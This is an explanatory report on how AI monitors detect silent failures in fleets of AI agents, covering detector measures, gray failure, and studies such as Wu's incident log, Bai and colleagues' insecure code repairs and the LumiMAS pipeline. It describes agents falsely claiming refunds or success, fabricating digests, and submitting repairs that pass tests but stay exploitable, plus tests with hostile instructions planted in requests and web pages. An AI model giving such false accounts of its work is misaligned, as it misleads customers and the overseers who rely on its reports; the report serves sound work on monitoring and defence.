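# How reliable AI agents are as monitors of other AI agents: silent failures, missed cases and false alarms

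## Agents, monitors and the measures of a detector

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal largely on its own. It uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, makes decisions in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task. This description follows *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and several other bodies. Organisations that run many agents increasingly use other AI models as monitors, which read the records of the agents' work and report what went wrong. A monitor can miss a failure or raise an alarm over sound work, and how far an organisation can rely on it depends on how often it does each.

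*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on an everyday job, customer service, in a simulated online shop. The shop has a written policy and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can read and change only through 15 software tools. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and if the customer can't do both, they want whichever saves more money. The agent has to find the order, calculate the savings ($54.04 for the return, $41.64 for the exchange), tell the customer both figures, get confirmation and enter the return of the bottle.

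A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the agent's final message. Its record is a transcript, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning if the operator keeps it. A shop that uses agents to handle returns and refunds may accumulate thousands of runs, often by copies of the same model with the same instructions. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation operates.

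A silent failure is a run in which the agent leaves the task undone and no error, crash or refusal signals it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a case from a simulated airline, in which the agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this.

### The limits of uptime checks and of human readers

Engineers monitor ordinary software by checking whether the service is up, how fast it answers and how many errors it returns. These checks work well for traditional programs because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, such a program throws an exception (an error signal) at the point where it fails. The phantom refund passes all of these checks. The server was up, the reply came quickly, and the request ended with status code 200, the web's standard code for success. *FailureAtlas*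 (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, describes a related case in which a relay program between the application and the model drops one of the user's messages and the model makes up an answer. The monitoring software counts the request as a success because the reply is well formed and on time.

Some operators have added signals that suit agents better. In a post on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's site, a team describes software that flags completed sessions with loops, tool errors or unusually high costs. These signals will catch an agent that keeps making the same call. They are much less help with another thing the team wants to know, whether the agent did what it claimed, because an agent can falsely claim to have issued a refund in a short, inexpensive run with no errors.

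In τ-bench, a program compares the final state of the database with the only state the designers count as correct for that task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this an unambiguous criterion of success, which is a slight overstatement. Yao and colleagues themselves note that an agent might enter a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but still produces the right database. Later audits, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), found that small ambiguities in the policy or the target state can change the verdict on a run. A live shop can't make the same comparison, because nobody has written down the correct outcome of each request in advance. A program could still check that every claimed refund has a matching entry, and a shop should do this. But the check would pass a refund that the policy forbids, and every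 other kind of task would need a new rule.

The remaining option is to read the transcripts. People are good at this. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an analysis of eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, the best detector was a human who read the output. But there is often too much to read. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts as long as a novel. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read all 900 of their transcripts by hand, each typically tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is feasible once, for a study. As a rough illustration, a transcript of 30,000 tokens is about 22,000 words and takes an hour and a half to read, so a fleet with 500 such runs a day would need more than ninety full-time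 readers. Refund chats may be far shorter, but a large shop also has far more of them.

A person reviewing agents' work needs expertise as well as speed. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. When software flags a possible compliance violation, a person who knows banking has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. The practical arrangement is therefore for an automated monitor to check everything and for people to review what it flags.

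### Three jobs that go by the name of monitoring

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, groups together detecting abnormal behaviour, diagnosing failures and assessing how agents work. For questions of reliability, it helps to distinguish between judging a single run, finding patterns across many runs, and investigating an incident afterwards.

Judging a single run means deciding whether it failed. Dubois and colleagues use the word "scanner" for any automated method for this kind of task, from a search for the phrase "not able" to a language model with detailed instructions. The more common word is "monitor", which means any automated check that examines runs and reports suspected problems. An LLM judge is a monitor in which a language model reads the transcript and returns a verdict or a score, without investigating further. An investigating agent can also search records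 and run queries, so it could look for the refund in the payment system before it reports. Either may also be asked to explain the failure, which is much harder. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) treats monitors that decide whether a run failed and monitors that name the decisive step as different kinds of tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but a monitor can correctly detect a failure and still misidentify its cause.

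Some problems become visible only when someone compares many runs. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Scale AI to do this. Agents called scouts read a sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses, which other agents, called investigators, test against every transcript in the collection. On a set of very hard academic questions, the system reported that in 94 of the 112 transcripts where the agent used Python and got the answer wrong, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. In 19 transcripts the agent cross-checked its answer, and none of those checks exposed the mistake. A person who read only one of these runs would see a wrong answer but could not tell that the flaw was common. Comparing runs can also show that the agent is not at fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests agents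 on many benchmarks, used automated log analysis and found a major bug in a τ-bench scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

An incident investigation begins once a failure is known. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's view, the investigator gathers the logs, fills in what is missing, reconstructs the events and then looks for root causes. Those include the organisation's own choices, as in aviation, where investigators routinely look beyond the technical fault to maintenance schedules, training and communication. This requires access to much more than transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, which evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and interview staff.

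Recall, precision and the other measures of a detector apply most directly to judging single runs. In an incident investigation, the failure is already known, and a claim about a pattern is judged by whether it describes a frequency correctly. In all three jobs, the monitor may produce findings. A finding is a specific claim that something went wrong, with its location and evidence, such as "message 14 promises a refund of $686, and the transcript contains no refund call". If the problem does not exist, the claim is a false-positive finding. One flagged run can carry several findings, some right and some wrong, so two researchers can publish different error rates for the same monitor because one counts runs and the other counts findings.

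### Four outcomes and what to divide by what

In an example set of 1,000 refund runs, 50 fail and the monitor flags 135 for review. Each run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it failed and whether the monitor flagged it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 50 |
| Sound runs | 95 (false positives, or false alarms) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
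| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The basic measures are all ratios of these numbers. They differ in what goes underneath the line.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all runs that are real failures | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Flag rate | share of all runs that the monitor sends for review | 135 / 1,000 | 13.5% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | share of real failures that the monitor flags | 40 / 50 | 80% |
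| False-positive rate | share of sound runs that the monitor wrongly flags | 95 / 950 | 10% |
| Precision | share of flagged runs that are real failures | 40 / 135 | about 30% |

Recall and precision are easy to confuse. The monitor flags 80% of the failures, which is its recall, but only about 30% of the runs it flags are failures, which is its precision. A reviewer who opens all 135 flagged runs will find nothing wrong with 95 of them. There are this many false alarms, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one sound run in ten, because there are nineteen sound runs for every failed one.

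Accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor classifies correctly, is a misleading measure. Here it is (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%. A monitor that never flags anything would score 95%, because it would get all 950 sound runs right and all 50 failures wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, the shop would be better off with no monitor than with one that catches four in five failures.

The measures also constrain one another. The 40 correctly flagged failures are a share of all failures and a share of all flags, so

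base rate × recall = flag rate × precision.

In the example, both sides come to 4%. Recall therefore cannot exceed the flag rate divided by the base rate. If 5% of runs fail and reviewers have time to check only 1% of runs, they can catch at most a fifth of the failures, even with a perfect monitor.

Many monitors return a score for each run instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a run goes to review. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the monitor's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound run, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one failure and one sound run, and if the monitor's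 yes or no is the only score available, AUROC is 0.85. Because AUROC is calculated over these pairs, it does not depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing monitors across data sets, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many alarms will be false.

In Advani's customer-service results, a small statistical classifier trained on the wording of transcripts reached an AUROC of about 0.83 at separating runs in which the agent falsely claimed success from runs that truly succeeded. When it flagged 5% of runs, its recall was 51% and its precision 72%. Recall rose to 72% when it flagged 10% of runs and 89% when it flagged 20%, while precision fell to 50% and then 31%. At a 10% flag rate, the best LLM judge had a recall of only 13% and a precision of 58%.

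The figures in that last comparison seem to come from test sets with different base rates. By the equation above, the classifier's figures imply a base rate of about 7%, and the judge's imply about 45%. The latter fits the much smaller test set on which Advani ran the judges, which had roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones. At a base rate of 45%, a monitor that flags a tenth of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the failures, so the judge's 13% is not as poor as it looks beside the classifier's 72%. The judge's precision of 58% is also less impressive than it looks, because flags placed at random would be right 45% of the time. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier's 0.83 is still well above the judge's 0.64.

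In daily operation, an organisation doesn't have all the figures in the table. If its reviewers open only the 135 flagged runs, they can calculate precision but not recall or the base rate, because they don't see the ten failures among the other 865. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked its log analysis by manually reviewing a sample of flagged logs, and correctly called the result precision. Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of unflagged transcripts as well.

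### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

The literature uses "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. One is the share of sound runs that the monitor flags, 10% in the example. The other is the share of flags that are wrong, 95 out of 135, or about 70%. Statisticians usually call the second the false discovery rate, and it equals 100% minus the precision. But *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) lists "False Positives Rate" among the names for the false discovery rate, so the second usage is not just carelessness. "False alarm rate" is even more ambiguous. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found four different formulas for it in security papers, one of which measures missed attacks.

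The difference can reverse a judgement about a tool. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 22.2%, which is the share of 360 findings from automated code scanners that researchers reviewed and judged wrong. About 78% of the findings were therefore right. If the shop's monitor wrongly flagged 22.2% of the 950 sound runs, with recall still at 80%, it would raise about 211 false flags and 40 correct ones, a precision of about 16%. Anyone reading the term in a paper or a vendor's brochure has to check the denominator. From here on, "false-positive rate" means only the share of sound runs that the monitor wrongly flags. Where a source uses the term for the share of flags that are wrong, this report gives the figure as precision or as a share of findings.

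## What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is a run that did not do what the user asked for, with nothing to signal this to the people who rely on it. Work on computer reliability has long had a similar idea, the unsignalled failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) distinguishes it from a signalled failure, in which the system detects the problem and warns its users. The paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, whereas an agent that fails silently in the sense used here usually delivers plenty of output.

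Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund. If the payment tool stops responding and the run ends with an error, ordinary monitoring will catch the crash. If the agent replies that it could not issue the refund, an uptime check can't distinguish the run from a success, but anyone who reads the last message can. If the agent claims a refund that the database does not contain, as in the airline case, the run is a false success, which Advani found to be common and hard for LLM judges to catch. A failure can also be silent when no database entry contradicts the agent, such as when it puts a wrong figure in a report.

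An agent that gets the correct result in a forbidden way has broken a rule, which is different from failing silently. If it enters the right return without the required confirmation, the customer still gets what they asked for, although the shop may care about the breach just as much as a silent failure. The distinction is less clear when the rule is part of the request. If the customer says "refund me, but not to my old card", an agent that uses the old card has not done the task.

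Gradual drift is different because it may involve no single failed run. Every month, an agent might grant slightly more exceptions to the returns policy, each defensible on its own. Avizienis and his co-authors described a similar decline in ordinary software, called "software aging", in which leaked memory or rounding errors build up until performance suffers. Evidence on how fast agents drift is poor. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that agents followed their own rules 94% of the time in their first ten sessions and 61% of the time by sessions 180 to 200. But the paper is a preprint from a company that proposes its own remedy, and it derives the decline from a sweeping law of "entropy", so the figures are useful mainly as an illustration of drift.

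People can also disagree about whether a run did what the user asked for. Avizienis et al. judged a system by its purpose, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users. They accepted that this makes some failures disputable, and that people may recognise them only by their consequences.

### Gray failure

The other half of the definition, the missing signal, depends on who is looking. Engineers of large cloud systems met this problem before anyone ran fleets of agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and reports that most serious problems there came from components that were still running but not working properly. For example, a network switch might drop a few packets at random, or a disk might become very slow.

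Huang and colleagues model a system and the applications that use it. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about its health and a reactor acts on that information, for instance by restarting a machine. A gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy. They call this mismatch "differential observability".

In one kind of incident, a virtual machine lost its network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. Its manager relied on heartbeats, regular signals that the machine was alive. These signals travelled through the host computer, bypassing the external network. The manager therefore classified the machine as healthy even though its programs could not communicate over the network, and recovery began only after a user complained.

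| | Observer sees no fault | Observer sees a fault |
|---|---|---|
| User sees no fault | No failure, or a minor one that the system still hides | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| User sees a fault | Gray failure | Open failure, such as a crash |

Silent failure is a wider category than gray failure because it includes faults that neither the observer nor the user detects. In the phantom refund case, the observer is the uptime monitor, which reports a healthy service. The case is a gray failure if the customer checks their bank account and finds the refund missing. If the customer never checks, neither detects the fault, and Huang and colleagues would put the case in the top left of the table, as no failure. That is reasonable for a network, which exists to serve its users, because they usually notice when it doesn't. It is less reasonable for an agent that writes reports, because a reader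 can accept a wrong number and act on it for months.

Wrong information about a system's health can also cause further damage. In one Azure incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, and a reporting bug hid this from the manager that distributed the data. The manager kept sending data until the server crashed. After a restart, the server looked healthy again and received more data, and the cycle repeated until the system removed the server. Its removal put more pressure on the remaining servers, which then failed in the same way.

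Such faults also become common when a task depends on many components. If a request fans out to *m* servers through a network with *n* core switches, the chance that it crosses one particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With four switches and ten servers, this is about 94%, so a single bad switch slows nearly every request. One tool that sometimes returns a wrong value probably affects a run with dozens of tool calls in much the same way.

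An agent can also notice failures itself, because it reads what its tools return, but it is much better at noticing explicit errors than plausible wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) placed single faults in the tools that agents used for 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as when the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a parameter. With others, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. Across 1,920 planned trials with six models, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

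The second figure overstates how well the agents detect faults. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had placed no fault, partly because the simulated environments produce genuine errors. Wrong values raised that rate by 32 points, and explicit errors raised it by about 65. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. None of the models tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, was among the strongest by the time the study appeared, and stronger ones may notice more. Wrong values still matter for monitors because once an agent accepts one, the rest of the run proceeds normally, and the transcript contains a successful call at the point where the failure began.

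### Twenty-two incidents in one working system

Faults in a system that somebody uses every day are messier than laboratory faults. *When Errors Become Narratives*, by the independent researcher Wei Wu, describes a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It answers messages and sends its owner daily digests. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and uses models from eight providers. It also has 4,286 unit tests (automated tests of small pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

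Wu collected all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, had a silent period when something was failing but all automated indicators stayed green, and ended with a full written analysis. Each analysis had to trace the chain of causes and identify what triggered the failure, what spread it and what concealed it. The silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

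Wu sorted the incidents by mechanism, after an earlier attempt to sort them by location showed the same mechanisms turning up in unrelated jobs.

| Class | Incidents | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Correct code meets unexpected behaviour in the operating system or another program | A malformed character killed a monitoring script, which stayed dead for seven days |
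| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | The code relies on a layout or format that does not hold in practice | A parser counted lines, so when a model left one out, every later field shifted by one |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An error occurs, but it disappears or loses its cause on the way to a person | An exhausted free quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | Stray content in the input becomes confident false output | A digest described an industry crisis that did not exist |
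| E. Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Someone forgets an operational step, or the tools for diagnosis can't see the fault | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Classes A, B, C and E would be familiar to any software engineer. The quota incident also shows that a failure can be silent even when an error message arrives. Wu counts a failure as silent if no signal reached a person in a form they could act on, and the owner could not tell from "Bad Gateway" that the problem was a quota.

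Wu sees something new in Class D, and the invented crisis is the clearest case. Every night, a job used a model to extract signals from about 290 notes, then used a model to find themes across the results. A malformed character cut off one request, and the service returned error 400 (bad request). The logging code wrote that error message to the same output stream as the data, so the script saved it as if it were an extracted signal. In the next step, the model was given a collection of error messages and instructed to find a theme. It wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the owner as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sent diagnostic messages to a separate stream.

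Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for this behaviour, in which the system turns an internal error into output that is fluent and fits the context but is false. In an ordinary gray failure, the observer gets no sign of trouble, but here the reader gets a false sign that the system is working. This is worse because a missing digest might at least have prompted the reader to ask about it.

The class includes three other incidents. In one, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question by telling the owner to change the Mac's disk permissions. In another, a model call failed and a fallback script filled a weekly review with leftover headings, then recorded that a model had written it. In the last, a digest announced a software release that had never happened, after the model received a list of research papers as background.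 Only the crisis and the permissions advice are clear cases of fail-plausible behaviour, because no model wrote the empty review, and the invented release came from true but unlabelled information, with no error involved. The mechanism is simple enough, though, that it probably occurs elsewhere.

The owner found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output, through reactions as vague as "this digest looks shallow". Unit tests found almost none, partly because a problem that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them. The checks Wu added afterwards would have at least half blocked 13 of the 15 if they had happened again. A large set of checks is evidently good at stopping known failures from coming back but poor at anticipating new ones. Wu also deliberately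 broke what a new check was supposed to protect, and discovered that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. A daily job in which a model criticised the previous day's output did better and found real problems, but it also wrongly reported that a text was truncated.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to other organisations, and Wu doesn't claim otherwise. They come from one system with one owner, who may read the output more attentively than most people would. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped to build the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. Failures that nobody had noticed by June are missing, so the longest silent failure may have lasted well over 60 days. The study does establish that all of these mechanisms can occur in a system with thousands of passing tests.

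### Repairs that pass their tests and remain insecure

Most of Wu's incidents began in the software around the models. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied failures in the agents' own work as they wrote and repaired security-sensitive code. They gave 150 tasks to each of seven agent frameworks, software packages that organise one or more model instances into an agent or team. They excluded 20 attempts that produced no valid output, which left 1,030 transcripts.

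Bai and colleagues put each piece of code through four levels of checks. The first two tested whether it was valid Python and whether it worked, including on any test cases that came with the task. Code that passed both would normally count as a success. The third was a security scan for dangerous patterns, and the fourth was a formula that estimated how easily an attacker could exploit the code, based mainly on places where outside input could reach a risky operation. These checks produced 252 suspected silent failures. Manual review confirmed 170 of them, so the automated screening had a precision of about 67%.

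In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input, a flaw that lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Such omissions, where the agent left out a protection the task called for, made up 82 of the confirmed failures (48.2%). In 36 (21.2%), the agent attempted a defence that an attacker could bypass. In the remaining 52 (30.6%), the agent introduced a weakness the original code did not have. Of these, 32 were in configuration, often in extra files that the multi-agent frameworks generated alongside the repair. Nobody had asked for those files, so the tests were unlikely to cover them.

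The 170 cases are 16.5% of the transcripts, but that is not an estimate of how often agents fail silently. The researchers chose later tasks to fill gaps in their classification, included 39 cases in which the agent had provided a partial defence, and would have missed any weakness that neither the scanner nor the formula picked up. They also ran every framework on one small, old model, GPT-4o-mini, and only on Python. Two of the researchers independently judged the same 35 cases and disagreed in five about whether there was a real failure.

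The transcripts also show how an omission passes from one agent to the next. In a file-reading task, a planning agent divided the work into steps but did not mention that users must be confined to a safe folder. The engineering agent implemented the plan as written, which let users request files elsewhere on the machine. The reviewing agent checked that the requested functions were there and approved the code. Each agent did roughly what the previous one had asked, and none of their instructions included the folder restriction. In 31 of the 115 confirmed failures from multi-agent frameworks, the problem began with the planner in this way. In another 56, it began with the agent that designed the software, and the reviewer again missed it.

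Bai and colleagues conclude that reviewers rarely intercepted these weaknesses. The selection of cases almost guarantees this result, because all 170 weaknesses were found in the final code, which excludes any that a reviewer caught and the team fixed. The study can show how reviewing agents miss weaknesses, but it does not measure their recall.

### A wrong figure from a valid query

A wrong answer to a question about business data has the same form as a right one, so there are no known dangerous patterns to look for, as there are in a security scan. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes an agent that let analysts at health insurers ask questions in plain English. A clinical reviewer wanted the hospital readmission rate since January 2024 for patients diagnosed with congestive heart failure who were members of Medicare Advantage (privately run plans within the US public insurance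 scheme for older people).

The agent wrote a valid database query but made three mistakes. It included people in Original Medicare, the government-run plan, as well as those in Medicare Advantage. It used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that lacked newer codes for heart failure. It also started counting a year too early. The evaluation still passed the answer because the query ran and returned a plausible number.

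Such a number is easy to accept because it looks plausible. For example, if 18% of the Medicare Advantage patients and 22% of the Original Medicare patients returned to hospital, and the groups were equal in size, mixing them would give a rate of 20%, which looks as plausible as the correct 18%. The wrong dates and missing codes would each shift the figure again, possibly back towards the right answer, so even a figure that looks correct is little evidence that the query is right.

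A monitor needs different evidence to detect each mistake. The wrong start date should be obvious to anyone who reads the query next to the request. The mixed population is harder to detect, because the data descriptions the agent relied on did not distinguish the two kinds of plan. A monitor would have to notice that the query had no condition for Medicare Advantage and then find out whether the data allowed one. The outdated codes might not appear in the transcript if the query referred only to a ready-made group called "heart failure". To find that mistake, a monitor would need the current official list of codes.

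The account comes from the consultancy Thoughtworks, which uses it to introduce a method it recommends. It gives neither the number the agent returned nor the correct one. A clinical reviewer who knew the subject caught the errors, and a reader without that knowledge would probably have used the figure.

### The evidence that reveals each kind of failure

Many silent failures are discovered only when someone compares the transcript with something outside it, such as the final state of the agent's environment. Anthropic calls this state the "outcome" in its engineering guidance.

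| What went wrong | What the transcript shows | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of an action | A claim with no matching tool call, or a call that reported success | System state |
| Misread request | A query or action that differs from the request | Original request, next to the query |
| Wrong value or outdated definition | A successful call and a plausible result | The source of the data, or a second source |
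| Missing requirement | Work that looks complete | Original request, plus a test of that requirement |
| Fabrication from stray content | Confident text, and the stray content if the record includes the model's input | Transcripts of earlier steps |
| Job that never ran | Nothing, because there is no transcript | The list of planned jobs, next to the list of completed runs |
| Forbidden route to a correct result | The missing or forbidden step | Transcript, next to the policy |
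| Gradual drift | A run that looks acceptable | Comparison with earlier runs |

Even a perfect reader of transcripts would miss some silent failures. The unscheduled job in Wu's system left no transcript. In Kraishan's tests with wrong values, the underlying data stayed correct and only the reply to the agent was false. If an agent passes such a value on to a customer, the transcript and the database are each internally consistent, and the error appears only when someone compares the two.

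A complete transcript can also omit what happened to the agent's messages after the model wrote them. An agent in Wu's system saved some notes under a filename that the surrounding software reserved for its own control messages. The software then instructed the model to reply with a short acknowledgement code whenever nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code before delivery. The owner received no replies for 13 hours, although a transcript would have shown the model answering every message as instructed.

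Comparing a run with other runs can also miss a fault that they share. In the code study, three or more of the seven frameworks made the same type of security error on 26 of the tasks, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 confirmed failures. A monitor that looked for runs that differed from the rest would have found little to report. The shared model, the shared tasks or the similar prompts may explain this, and Bai and colleagues could not separate these causes.

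Even direct access to the system does not always show whether something failed. In Wu's study, a backup failed silently for 60 days because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to an external disk. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned empty results, which were recorded as normal. An investigating agent with limited permissions could make the same mistake, so it needs to distinguish a search that found no records from one that the system blocked.

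## How reviewing agents are deployed over a fleet

Because different silent failures show up in different evidence, an operator with thousands of runs a day can use several monitors in sequence. Those that need the least compute check every run and pass suspicious runs on to those that need more, and people see only what is left. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, built and timed several such stages for teams of agents. The times and token counts below are rough averages from their tests.

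| Stage | What it reads | Cost per run | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Every event in the run | Storage | None by itself, but every later stage depends on it |
| Fixed rules | A few fields, such as error codes and amounts | Almost nothing | Problems that somebody has already thought of |
| Statistical detector | Durations, token counts, tool use, wording | 0.06 seconds | Runs that look unusual |
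| LLM judge | The transcript, next to the request | 8 seconds and 4,000 tokens | Misread requests, claims with no matching action |
| Investigating agent | The transcript and other records | 17 seconds with search tools, more with a full investigation | Claims that the records contradict |
| Human reviewer | The finding and its evidence | Minutes to hours | Cases that need judgement or knowledge of the business |

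### One refund through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund $120 for a broken kettle. The agent finds the order and calls the payment tool, which returns "accepted". The agent tells the customer the money is on its way, and the run ends. An hour later the payment company rejects the refund because the customer's card has expired.

LumiMAS logs seven kinds of event: the start and end of the whole application, the start and end of each agent's work, each call to a language model, each use of a tool, and each error. A log like this would contain the refund call and the reply "accepted", but not the rejection, which happened later in another company's system. It must include the payment reference, because no later stage can look up the refund without it.

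The shop's fixed rules might flag any run with an error, more than 20 tool calls or a refund above $500. The kettle run has none of these. The statistical detector compares the run with earlier ones and classes it as normal, because thousands of successful refunds look the same. An LLM judge would catch a refund for the wrong item or a missing call to the payment tool, but this run contains a request, a matching call and a reply that seems to confirm the refund. A careful judge could flag that "accepted" does not mean "paid", but it has no way to check whether the refund was paid.

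An investigating agent catches this failure if it has permission to read the payment records. It looks up the reference, finds the rejection and reports it with the evidence attached. But if the stages run in a strict sequence, the investigating agent never receives this run, because no earlier stage flagged it. Later stages can't recover failures that an earlier stage missed, so the operator has to send some unflagged runs straight to the later stages, either at random or because they involve money.

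A person then checks the finding, which takes a few minutes if it points to the right line of the transcript and the right payment record. The shop pays the customer by another route. It also changes the tool to return "pending", and adds a test in which the payment company rejects a refund and a rule that checks every refund's status the next day. With these changes, the cheapest stage can catch a failure that previously needed the most expensive ones.

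Developers do the same with larger failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned unwanted behaviour by a long-running internal model into new evaluations. OpenAI says better results on those evaluations coincided with safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures.

### LumiMAS: a detector, a filter and a search for the cause

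LumiMAS uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. Solomon and colleagues trained them on over 2,000 simulated normal runs of each application. The networks therefore rebuild normal runs accurately and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error works as an anomaly score. One autoencoder receives figures about each agent's work, such as how long it took and how many tokens and tools it used. Another receives the text of the model's outputs, converted into numbers that represent its meaning. A third combines the compressed versions of both.

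The researchers tested the combined detector on five types of fault, with 100 faulty and 100 sound runs in each test set. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and the LLM judge used GPT-4o.

| Fault | Detector: recall | Detector: false-positive rate | LLM judge: recall | LLM judge: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
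| Hostile instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Hostile instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in the agents' database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

The detector did best with the hostile web pages, which led agents from link to link and so changed the steps they took. It did no better than chance when the database contained false information, and it flagged a larger share of sound runs than of faulty ones. This is to be expected, since looking up a false fact takes the same steps as looking up a true one. The judge was much better at catching false information because the problem was in the text.

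The detector did well on invented facts, but Solomon and colleagues designed that application so that an invention would affect measurable features such as running time. Many silent failures in real systems have no such effect. The researchers also acknowledge that LumiMAS does not focus on failures of verification, where an agent checks its work badly or not at all. A false success often involves such a failure, so these results give little indication of how many false successes the detector would catch.

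When the detector flags a run, a classification agent reads the log and assigns one of six labels: the five types of fault, or "benign". A benign label cancels the alarm. Adding this step lowered the false-positive rate by about 60% on average. Across all its tests, the detector had an average recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 27%. In a fleet where failures are rarer than in the test sets, say 50 in 1,000 runs, those rates would produce about 38 correct flags and 254 false ones, a precision of 13%. Removing 60% of the false flags would leave about 101 of them and raise precision to roughly 27%.

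That best case assumes that the filter never discards a real failure. The filter also can't recover the 12 failures that the detector missed. In return, a language model has to read only 292 runs instead of 1,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how much a missed failure costs, since 4,000 tokens is not much to use on a run that moves hundreds of dollars.

The classification agent was less reliable at naming the type of fault. It correctly identified 78% of the biased cases but often labelled hostile input as invention. An operator who routed alarms by these labels would send many to the wrong team.

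The last part of LumiMAS is a cause-finding agent. It takes the label, reads the log in chronological order, names the first agent that introduced the problem and explains how the problem spread. Its instructions include a warning not to choose agent 1 automatically, which suggests that earlier versions did. It located the source of hostile input better than the LLM judges did, and the source of bias and invention slightly worse. Its explanations and the classifier's together scored 7.5 out of 10 on an automated scale, and human experts who rated a subset found that the explanations generally fitted the faults.

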